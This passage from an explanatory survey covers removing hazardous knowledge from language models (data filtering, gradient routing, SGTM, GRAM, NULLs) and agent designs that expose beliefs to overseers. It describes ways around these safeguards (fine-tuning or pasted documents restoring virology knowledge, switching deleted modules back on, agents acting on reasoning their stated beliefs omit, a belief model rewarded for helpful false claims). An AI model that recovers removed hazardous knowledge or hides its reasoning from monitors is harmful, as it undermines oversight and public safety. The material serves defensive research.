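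Later work on filtering gives only indirect evidence about whether models can infer what was left out. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the attacker needed about four times as many tokens to restore medical knowledge after removal as after masking. The masked model had never trained to produce medical words, but it had read them in context, which Rathi and Radford had warned might give it some idea of what the words meant. However, the effect of filtering increased with model size, when it should have shrunk if larger models were filling the gaps by inference. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, though, and they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that slip through the filter, or from a handful of examples that a search tool finds.

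No filter can block assembly completely, because the pieces come from text the developer wanted to keep. The defence has to assess a user's questions together, using something like Bengio and colleagues' limit on total harm or Anthropic's 30-day record of traffic. Filtering still makes assembly harder for a beginner. Someone who does not know how the coin vanishes may not think to ask about cuffs, and a model trained without the explanation is less able to suggest the question.

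### What the missing knowledge costs to supply

In a 2026 online discussion of GRAM, a method for switching knowledge off in separate parts of a model, one question was whether leaving knowledge out is still worthwhile once a model can learn or work out whatever is missing. The reply, posted with Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues' account of the method, argues that filtering still helps against an attacker who puts large amounts of virology into the prompt, for two reasons. The attacker must pay for the model to process perhaps millions of tokens, which would be unnecessary if the model already knew the subject. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can also check the prompt and intervene before the model produces any dangerous instructions.

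The argument about effort is strong when an attacker needs knowledge of a whole field, but much weaker when they need a single fact. In the test with abstracts, one paragraph was enough. An attacker who lacks only a temperature or quantity has very little to supply if they have a document that gives it. O'Brien and colleagues observe that the model adds little here, since anyone able to run the search could read the result. That is true for an expert, but a beginner may need the model to explain the document.

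The better argument for filtering is that it makes misuse easier to monitor. An attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, so the classifiers that already screen prompts would have a page of technical text to examine instead of a short, innocent-looking question. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length to solve a problem in the subject, which gives a classifier still more text to check. Filtering also helps when a disguised question gets past the classifier, because the model has little knowledge of the subject to answer it with.

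### Giving the knowledge back to vetted users

A filtered model has the same abilities for every user, so a vetted virologist loses as much as an anonymous user. Training a separate model for each group would solve this, but Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call the cost prohibitive in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They designed GRAM to get the same effect from a single training run.

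Rathi and Radford suggest that the developer could instead teach the missing material to a copy of the finished filtered model and keep that copy for trusted users. They find that most of the gains from filtering come early, and infer that adding the material back would be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker.

A third option uses the model's ability to read supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a provider connect a filtered model to databases of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. The model's weights would then hold much less of the restricted information than the weights of an ordinary model with an added store. SILO already works this way for copyrighted books. For hazardous knowledge, the arrangement is still only a proposal, and anything the filter missed would remain in the weights that every user shares.

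### Why the reply fails for published weights

All of this depends on someone watching the prompts, and nobody sees what people paste into a published or stolen model running on their own machines. They can connect it to any search tool or database. They can also fine-tune it first, and fine-tuning combined with a supplied document defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

Filtering has the most to offer in published models. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, argues that refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only when users reach a model through an interface that the developer monitors. Without that interface, filtering lasts longer than those safeguards, but the best remedy for its main weakness is also unavailable.

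O'Brien has since warned that companies may be wrongly treating filtering as a robust solution for published models. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models become more capable. He says developers need a way to stop a published model from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it when someone supplies it, and he thinks the obstacle is missing science rather than a shortage of computing power.

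## Removable modules: gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM

Filtering takes a separate training run for every combination of subjects that a developer wants to offer. Removable modules avoid the extra runs. The model trains on virology papers, for example, along with everything else, but the training procedure is designed to confine what the model learns from them to a small, known set of weights. The developer can then delete those weights or switch them off for some users.

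The developer has to choose the place before training starts, because ordinary training scatters facts across the layers, as Hochman and colleagues found.

### Choosing which weights learn

Each training step has two halves. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. In the backward pass, software calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then adjusts the weight:

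new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask m, which depends on the kind of text. In its simplest form:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m × gradient.

Suppose a network uses two weights, both 0.50, to predict a sentence about viruses. Each weight gets a gradient of 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first weight belongs to the shared part of the network, where m = 0 for virology, so it stays at 0.50. The second belongs to the part reserved for virology, where m = 1, so it falls to 0.30. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which is called ablation.

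### Gradient routing in 2024

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In one experiment, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They worked in three steps:

1. They added new neurons to some of the layers.
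2. On selected tokens in the forest stories, they slowed or even reversed learning in the original neurons, so that the new ones did most of the learning.
3. They deleted the new neurons and trained the model briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

When the researchers labelled every forest story, a model trained on filtered data was the hardest to retrain on forests. When they left some of the stories unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. However, gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the remaining stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text they routed.

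The result with missing labels is surprising because an unlabelled forest story can change any weight in the network. Cloud and colleagues attribute it to an effect they call absorption. The labelled stories build features for forests in the new neurons, and those features also help predict the unlabelled forest stories. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so those weights learn less about forests. In another experiment, they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of a model's internal state. Afterwards, the tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also lined up with that dimension.

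They also tried the method on virology, in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by even more, 1.94, on general web text. After some retraining on both kinds of text, the loss was still 0.18 above its starting point on biology but only 0.03 above on web text. This comparison is biased in the method's favour, because the retraining used only two biology documents. The experiment suggested that a developer could choose where a model stores knowledge, but removing that knowledge still harmed the model's performance on other text.

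### SGTM: masking each weight's own gradient

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes the procedure to reduce that harm. Its version, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject and sorts the training text into three groups.

| Text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
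| Labelled as harmless | Reserved weights set to zero | Shared weights only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

Training on harmless text uses the shared weights alone, so the model should still function after the developer deletes the reserved ones. The 2024 version of gradient routing masked the signals passing between parts of the network, which disturbed learning elsewhere and still let unwanted text change some of the shared weights. For unwanted text, SGTM calculates every gradient as usual and then sets those of the shared weights to zero.

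To measure how much unwanted knowledge escapes into the shared weights, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens:

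leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 1, because the model would learn from all of it. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, a large model would tolerate labelling mistakes better than a small one, but all of these models are tiny.

In a second test, which used real articles, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They compared the result with a weak filter, which discarded articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also discarded medicine, chemistry and the environment.

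At the same level of general performance, SGTM predicted biology worse than either filtered model. It also kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed, while learning less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model did, which helps when articles mix subjects. But SGTM needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance as a model trained on everything.

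The researchers then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. The comparison included Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model to scramble its internal state when it processes text on the unwanted subject.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
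| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Under attack, the SGTM model took seven times as long as the RMU model to recover the removed knowledge, and exactly as long as the strictly filtered model. Some of this resistance may come from SGTM's weaker general performance. The researchers also attacked a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at SGTM's level of general performance, and its recovery resembled SGTM's in the later stages.

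### GRAM: a core and several modules

SGTM reserves weights for one subject. Roland and colleagues wanted a model with several, each of which an operator could switch on or off separately. In GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, every layer has a large core MLP and a small extra MLP for each dual-use subject. The layer adds up the outputs of those that are on:

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in).

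Here h_in is the internal state that enters the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1.

Suppose that the core contributes 3.0 to one number in the internal state, the virology module 0.4 and the cybersecurity module −0.2. The operator uses the same weights for every user and changes only the switches. For a virologist, the switches are (1, 1, 0) and the layer outputs 3.4. For a security firm, they are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 2.8. For an anonymous user, they are (1, 0, 0) and the output is 3.0.

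During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model are used and which are updated. The table shows the settings from the main experiment on dual-use subjects. "Core" includes everything the subjects share, such as the attention weights.

| Batch | Share of such batches | Parts that are on | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 80% | Core | Core |
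| General text | 20% | Core and one random module | Both |
| Virology | 50% | Core and virology module | Virology module |
| Virology | 50% | Core and virology module | Both |

Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text. In this experiment, training froze them for only half the batches of such text. For the other half, it updated them directly on virology papers, so the confinement is deliberately incomplete.

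### The compute ratio

To compare models of different sizes on different subjects, Roland and colleagues convert each loss into an amount of training. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each subject along the way. Then they work out how far into its training the baseline matched the model they are testing:

compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach the tested model's loss / baseline steps in the full run.

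The number of steps comes from a curve fitted to the baseline's progress, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of steps and A, s₀ and α are constants.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.50 on virology, and the fit gives s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1. With its virology module off, a GRAM model has a loss of 2.68. Its compute ratio is

(2.50 / 2.68)^(1/0.1) = 0.933^10 ≈ 0.50.

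The model predicts virology as well as the baseline did after 5,000 steps. The ratio should be near 1 for subjects the operator keeps and low for subjects they remove.

In this example, a ratio of 0.50 corresponds to a rise in loss of only 7%, and it does not mean that the model has lost half of its knowledge of virology. Much of a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which a model learns from other text, so even a model that has never seen such a paper scores well above zero. The ratio is most useful for comparing a method with filtering on the same subject.

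### Removing a topic from children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on a model with 26 million parameters, trained on about two million machine-written children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. They gave four topics their own modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Stories on the other 44 topics made up the general text.

The researchers compared GRAM with three other methods. Filtering needed five separate models, one trained on general stories alone and four that each added one topic. For low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they trained a model on general stories only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on, called an adapter, on each topic. The third method, MaxEnt, tries to remove a topic from a finished model by training it to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens whenever the topic comes up.

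The table gives average compute ratios. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 128 short passages from every removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

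GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering in every column and took one training run instead of five. Fine-tuning restored almost everything MaxEnt had suppressed. LoRA had the lowest scores on removed topics, but it was also worse at general stories, so its low scores partly reflect a weaker model.

The models' writing illustrates these numbers. The researchers gave them the start of a story in which a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise. With its alien module on, the GRAM model wrote that he found a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it wrote that he saw tiny robots at work in the fields. The second story is still coherent, and nothing in it suggests the model is missing a topic.

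The results depend on how often the core learns from the special topics. When the core never learned from them, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for kept topics. When it always learned from them, the ratios rose to 0.89 for removed topics and 1.04 for kept topics, and fine-tuning raised the ratio for removed topics to 0.97. A developer who wants to give vetted users a better virology model therefore has to accept that more virology knowledge will remain in the model everyone else uses.

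Switching on random modules while training on general stories involves a similar trade-off. When training never did this, switching a module on later lowered the model's ratio on general stories from 0.98 to 0.87, because the module had not been trained on them. When training switched on a random module for every general story, the core came to depend on having one, and its ratio fell to 0.79 without it. The researchers recommend moderate values for both settings.

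They also raised the number of special topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their total share of the text at a fifth. General performance stayed at about 0.88, and performance on removed topics stayed well below performance on kept ones.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module had 49 million parameters. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the virology papers, so a model without a virology module would not do badly on virology just because it had never seen an academic paper.

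GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, both on general text and on the kept and removed subjects. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. The operator could also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As this number increased, the compute ratio for the module's subject rose smoothly, while the ratio for general text stayed at about 1.

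The researchers looked at where the extra loss fell within individual sentences. In one about a herpes virus, deleting the module made terms such as "latency" and "viral" much harder to predict but hardly affected predictions of the grammar around them. This pattern is consistent with the module holding the subject knowledge and the core holding the language, though the researchers chose these sentences as illustrations. When the loss is concentrated this way, an average over all tokens understates the loss on the technical terms.

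To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens from each removed subject, or about half a million tokens per subject. They allowed up to 200 passes over the sample and kept the best result. GRAM, LoRA and filtering all resisted the attack well. MaxEnt mostly failed again, which suggests that its training had stopped the model from expressing the knowledge but left it in the weights.

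Half a million tokens is a small sample, about 1.3% of the text from which each module had learned its subject. The attacker could train on it repeatedly but had no new text to add. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens of biology to undo SGTM in a smaller model, and O'Brien and colleagues' attack on filtered models ran for 305 million. Roland and colleagues say that a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model. Their test shows that a small sample doesn't bring a subject back, but it doesn't show how much text would.

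### Adapters as removable knowledge

LoRA performed about as well as GRAM in this experiment. An adapter leaves a large grid of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow grids, B and A:

adapted weights = W + BA.

In the 800-million-parameter model, W has 1,600 × 6,400 = 10.24 million numbers. The adapter's two grids, with a width of 128, have 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) = 1.02 million in total, a tenth as many. The researchers trained one set of adapters for each subject, on top of a model trained only on general text.

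Removing an adapter is simple to reason about because the model underneath never trained on the labelled virology papers, so what remains is a filtered model. With GRAM, the developer has to trust that the masks kept virology out of the core, even though the core learned from half of the virology batches. For a developer with good labels, the adapter may be the safer choice as well as the more familiar one.

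The conditions suited LoRA, since each subject had little text and the model trained on it only once. Earlier research suggests that adapters may be too small to absorb a lot of new material. When Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as adapters instead of MLPs, the results hardly changed, so any difference between the methods comes from how training uses the data.

GRAM performed as well on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, whereas combining several LoRA adapters made performance worse on every subject. Four modules that can each be on or off allow 16 configurations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. The reported results cover six of these (no modules, each module alone, and all four together). Extrapolating from them, combinations of two or three modules may work equally well.

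In an online post about the work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues ask how GRAM really differs from LoRA. They found that GRAM did better in only two cases, combining modules and handling missing labels, and they are not sure that either result will hold in general.

### When half the labels are missing

For the test with missing labels, the researchers used models with 400 million parameters and removed the labels from half of the training text. The filter and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text, so the shared weights were trained on half of the virology papers. For an unlabelled batch, GRAM switched on every module and updated all of its weights.

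With the modules off, GRAM's average ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both of the other methods. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below their 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the lower ratio on the four subjects to absorption. The virology module, for example, already had virology features from the labelled half, so it took up most of what there was to learn from the unlabelled half.

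This is the best argument for accepting GRAM's extra complexity, because no developer can label a whole training set correctly. But the researchers removed labels at random, while a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. For example, it catches a technical paper but misses a forum post that describes the same procedure in everyday words. A module trained on the paper may not absorb the post, because the two look so different. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a subject for future research.

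### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The researchers also trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text in proportion. At each size they compared GRAM with LoRA and with one filtered model, with virology kept and the other subjects removed. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general language from any text, while a larger one also learns the details of each subject, which a filtered model cannot learn for the removed subjects.

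The trend is relative to a baseline that also improves with size. A bigger model falls further behind its baseline on a removed subject, but it still predicts that subject better than a smaller model does. An attacker cares about absolute performance, and if that keeps rising, a large enough model could become useful for dangerous work even with its module deleted.

Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but the attack used half a million tokens at every size. That is about 22% of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training data, and about 0.2% for the largest. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the attack being about a hundred times smaller relative to the training data, an effect Roland and colleagues expected. The two largest sizes also had only one run each, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which the researchers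 attribute to a change in how they combined gradients.

### NULLs: a switch for every document

GRAM needs a module for every subject, which is practical for four or twenty but not for millions. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), published a month before GRAM, describes a method that can switch off single documents. Its models, called NULLs, have some shared neurons that are always on and a large pool of others, called sinks. Each source of text, such as one Wikipedia article, switches on its own small set of sinks. A random-number generator picks the set using the article's title as its starting point, so the software can recreate it later.

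The method relies on interference between documents, rather than a mask, to keep facts unique to one article out of the shared neurons. Every document in the training set updates the shared neurons, whereas only a small fraction of documents update a given sink. A fact that appears in one article is therefore learned first in that article's sinks. The error then disappears, and updates from other documents gradually erase whatever the shared neurons had begun to learn about the fact. Facts repeated in many articles build up in the shared neurons.

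Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, of which each article used 100. They tested recall with fill-in-the-blank questions and a score called the truth ratio:

truth ratio = probability of the correct answer / average probability of plausible wrong answers.

They adjusted the probabilities for answer length and counted a ratio above 1 as knowing the fact. To test removal, they switched off an article's sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. Scores for facts found only in the removed article mostly fell toward zero, but the model retained facts that also appeared in other articles. The scores closely matched those of a model trained without the article.

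In another test they removed the seven Harry Potter novels from a model trained mostly on web pages. They then fine-tuned the model on part of the novels, and it relearned them no faster than a model that had never seen them. Ten steps of fine-tuning undid Negative Preference Optimization, the unlearning method that Zhao and colleagues had compared with deleting database entries. Computer-optimised prompts designed to extract the text got no more of it from the model with the novels removed than from the one trained without them. NULLs also matched an ordinary model on four general tests, averaging 56.0% against 55.5%.

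The design suits copyright and privacy better than hazardous knowledge because it removes only what a single source reported. That is what a publisher needs when it withdraws an article. But a method for making a toxin may appear in dozens of papers, and the model would then store it in the shared neurons. A safety team could define all those papers as one source, as the researchers did with the novels, but it would have to do so before training and would need the same labels that a data filter needs.

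The sinks are also a weak barrier against someone who has the weights. In the experiments, the researchers switched the unwanted sinks off but left their contents in place, so anyone who knows an article's title and the random-number procedure can work out which sinks to switch back on. The developer can instead set those neurons permanently to zero, though this slightly weakens the storage of other articles. Two articles share on average 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks, so deleting one article's sinks would remove about one in a hundred from each of the others.

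### From prediction loss to dangerous tasks

Nearly all of these results come from measuring how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues chose this measure because their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities such as WMDP. Roland and colleagues also report only loss, which usually tracks performance on real tasks but may miss something important. Nobody has yet had an expert judge an experiment plan written by a GRAM model with its virology module turned off.

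Assistants also go through more training after learning to predict text, including refusal training. Roland and colleagues do not know whether those later stages would strengthen or weaken the separation. Conversations with users mix subjects and have no labels indicating which module should learn from them. Without a rule for routing this text, the core could learn virology from the examples that teach the model how to discuss it.

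Modules also share the weaknesses of filtering. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to an attacker who pastes the missing material into the prompt. Entanglement also limits both methods equally.

A company that runs its own model could use the modules to back up its classifiers, as filtering does. It would still have to decide who may use each module, as Anthropic does with the classifiers on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A thief who copied the complete weights would get every module, unless the company stored the modules separately.

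Anthropic says that none of its production models uses GRAM and that it is not sure any ever will. Roland and colleagues say that building the method into a commercial training run would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

### Deleting modules before publishing the weights

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weights models, which anyone can download. Anthropic published a statement that month opposing a ban. It wrote that there may be promising ways to make such models safer, and cited its modular training research with the company AE Studio as an example. Anthropic did not explain how this would work, and it has an interest in the success of research it took part in.

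Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could train one model, delete the dual-use modules and publish the rest, while keeping the full version on its own servers for vetted users. The developer has to delete the modules rather than switch them off, because anyone with the published model could switch them back on by changing mᵢ from 0 to 1.

On the evidence so far, the published part would be about as safe as a filtered model of the same size. It might be safer if many hazardous documents had been missed in labelling, since filtering would have left their content in the shared weights. Training one model for both purposes also removes a reason to publish the full version, because the developer doesn't have to pay for a second training run to get a restricted one.

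GRAM does not stop the core from learning virology later, a weakness O'Brien also identified in filtered models. People who download the core could also restore the original module without any training if a copy leaked, and the developer could not recall the cores already in circulation.

The same statement calls for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. For a model with deleted modules, such a test would need to give the attacker far more than half a million tokens and score answers to real questions instead of prediction loss.

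## Agents that keep beliefs or outside data apart from the choice of action

Unlike removable modules, which divide a model's weights by subject, these designs divide an agent into a part that records information and a part that decides what to do. People or software can then check what passes between the parts. ABBEL and Agent-BRACE separate beliefs from actions, mainly to help agents perform long tasks. CaMeL separates outside data from plans to stop hostile text from taking control of an agent.

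### What a belief state is

An agent that works for hundreds of steps cannot easily reread everything that has happened. It can instead keep a belief state, a summary of what it knows that is sufficient for choosing the next action. In its exact form, a belief state gives a probability for every state the world might be in:

belief state = P(state of the world | everything the agent has seen and done).

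Suppose a household robot is looking for a key that is equally likely to be in any of four drawers. It glances into the first drawer and sees no key, but its glances miss a key one time in five. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the key is in the first drawer falls from 0.25 to

(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.80 ≈ 0.06.

The probability for each of the other drawers rises to 0.25 / 0.80, or about 0.31. If the robot then glances into the second drawer and again sees nothing, the first two drawers end up at about 0.08 each and the other two at about 0.42 each. Checking the first two drawers in the opposite order would give the same numbers, so the robot can forget the order and keep only the four probabilities.

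Most tasks for language models have far too many possible states to list this way, so the agent writes its belief state in ordinary sentences.

### ABBEL: acting on a written belief

In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) make an agent act on its written belief alone. Software calls the same language model twice at each step:

1. The model receives the rules of the task, its previous belief, its last action and the result. It writes an updated belief.
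2. The model receives the rules and the updated belief, and chooses an action.

In Wordle, the player has six tries to guess a five-letter word. In one game, the secret word was GUARD, and the model's belief listed C, O, N and Y as absent and R as present but not in second place. The model guessed STARE and learned that A and R were in the right places and that S, T and E were absent. Its new belief listed seven excluded letters, with A in third place and R in fourth. The model based its next guess on that short note, not on the earlier guesses.

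Lidayan and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, two guessing games, a murder mystery and a customer-service task. On most of these, Gemini did at least as well as it did with the full history. The DeepSeek models generally lost more performance. The beliefs were usually much shorter than the history after the first few steps, and people could understand them.

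The short record also caused new mistakes. In a game of Mastermind, DeepSeek R1 falsely recalled feedback on a guess it had never made, and so ruled out the correct code. With the full history, it could have checked whether it had made that guess. In the customer-service task, when a customer answered "I'm not sure", the agent's belief didn't change, so it asked the same question again.

Training reduced these problems. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a three-character version of Wordle and rewarded it whenever its written belief matched the exact one, which software can calculate for a game this simple. After this training, the model outperformed one trained with the full history by about 20%. They also trained models to search a collection of documents for the answers to two questions at a time, and tested them on up to 16 questions at a time. The table gives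 the average number of correct answers and, in brackets, the largest number of tokens the model had to process at once.

| Questions in the task | Full history | ABBEL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 (1,787) | 0.73 (678) |
| 8 | 2.54 (6,407) | 2.40 (895) |
| 16 | 3.06 (9,608) | 3.57 (1,012) |

ABBEL was more accurate only on the longest tasks, but it used far less memory on all of them. In a programming task where the agent had to ask a simulated user what the code should do, ABBEL's programs passed 46.6% of the tests, compared with 52.6% for the model with the full history.

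This design is useful as a barrier because everything the agent learns during a task has to pass through readable text before it can affect an action. If an operator deletes the line about R from the Wordle belief, the model has no other record of that clue. But the model can still find English words that fit the remaining letters, using knowledge in its weights that never appears in the belief. An agent helping to make a toxin could likewise draw on chemistry in its weights, and an operator who read only its beliefs might see just the results of its last few steps.

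The belief text may also contain plans. In a game of Twenty Questions, Gemini ended its summary of the facts with a decision about what to investigate next. An operator who wanted to keep plans out would need a stricter format.

### Agent-BRACE: separate models for belief and action

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to record beliefs and another to choose actions. The belief model writes a list of claims, each with one of seven certainty labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". Its instructions forbid plans, intentions and recommendations, so it may write that the key is probably in the living room but not that the agent should go there. The policy model then chooses an action from the goal, the list of claims and the latest observation. Because it sees that observation directly, deleting a claim from the list does not hide something the agent has only just seen.

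Both models start as copies of the same language model and learn together by reinforcement learning. The policy model earns a reward only when the agent completes its task. The belief model's reward is

format × ¼ × (consistency + accuracy + variety + success).

The format score is zero if the model breaks the required structure, which cancels the other scores. A larger language model judges whether each update incorporates the new observation and whether the claims are true. The variety score rewards the use of different certainty labels, and the success score depends on whether the agent completes the task.

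The last term makes the separation less complete than it looks. LawZero's Predictor would never earn a reward for the effects of its answers, whereas Agent-BRACE's belief model earns one when its claims lead the policy to succeed. The belief model could therefore earn part of its reward for claims that help the policy even if they are false. The accuracy term counteracts this only to the extent that the judging model can check the claims.

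Singh and colleagues trained the system on Quest, a text adventure in which the player explores rooms and finds objects. They tested it on harder quests, treasure hunts and cooking games. The table gives the percentage of games completed by models with 4 billion parameters. The first column is for a model trained by the same method to act directly from the full history. For the last column, the researchers trained only the policy and left the belief model unchanged.

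| Game | Full history | Agent-BRACE | Belief model left untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quest | 74.0 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| Treasure | 72.5 | 81.0 | 57.0 |
| Cooking | 75.5 | 69.0 | 35.5 |
| Average | 74.0 | 79.3 | 56.7 |

The gain was larger for a 3-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 58.3% to 72.8%. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, Agent-BRACE completed 30.7% of the tasks, compared with 27.9% for the model with the full history.

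Rewarding more accurate beliefs did not always produce better actions. On Cooking, the exception in the table, Agent-BRACE did slightly worse than the same language model with no extra training, which completed 69.5%. Without the rewards for accuracy and consistency, Agent-BRACE's score on Cooking rose to 82.0%, but its average over the three games fell to 75.3%.

In the last column, the policy did much worse when the belief model had not learned alongside it, which matters to anyone who hopes to certify one belief model and attach it to many agents. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) nevertheless proposes a similar arrangement, in which a separate model estimates the present and future state of the world and an existing language model chooses the actions.

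An operator who relied on the certainty labels would also need to know how accurate they are. Claims marked "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time, but more than half of the claims marked "unknown" were also true. The researchers evaluated the labels with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, where 0 is perfect. The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. They describe this as better than chance, but a model that gave every claim a probability of 0.5 would score better, at 0.25. The score is probably poor partly because they counted "unknown" as a probability of zero.

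### Whether the stated belief drives the action

Reading an agent's beliefs helps an operator predict its actions only if the agent acts on the beliefs it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked language models for the probability that a patient had some condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient.

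Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 40 patients, then diagnoses 20 of them and clears the other 20. If the stated 30% reflects all the information the model used, the disease should be about equally common in both groups. If 9 of the diagnosed patients have it and only 3 of the cleared ones do, the model used information that its stated probability left out. Researchers can run this test without knowing how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

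The test covered four medical tasks and four systems: GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations failed, but by different amounts. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with more reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. The stronger models' stated probabilities were incomplete but still informative.

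Smolin and Wilder (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which covers newer models. They asked each model 16 different questions about each case, such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease and whether to order a test. They then checked whether one hidden number per case, z, could predict the answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they used

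logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z),

where a and b are constants for each question. With b above zero, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The single number predicted the most capable models' answers well and the weakest models' poorly. In the best models, simply asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other answers.

They also described the same decision in different ways. A model might be told that it should act if the probability exceeds one third, that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it can bet one point to win two. All three imply a threshold of one third. Weaker models often needed more confidence to place the bet, but the strongest models' thresholds hardly changed with the wording.

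A belief can also change between the time an agent records it and the time it acts. Smolin and Wilder repeatedly had two models reason about the same case and then give a probability. About half of the variation in the models' answers depended on which line of reasoning they followed. In Wordle and Mastermind, ABBEL's agents reason after reading the belief and before choosing an action, so an operator who checks only the belief may miss a later change.

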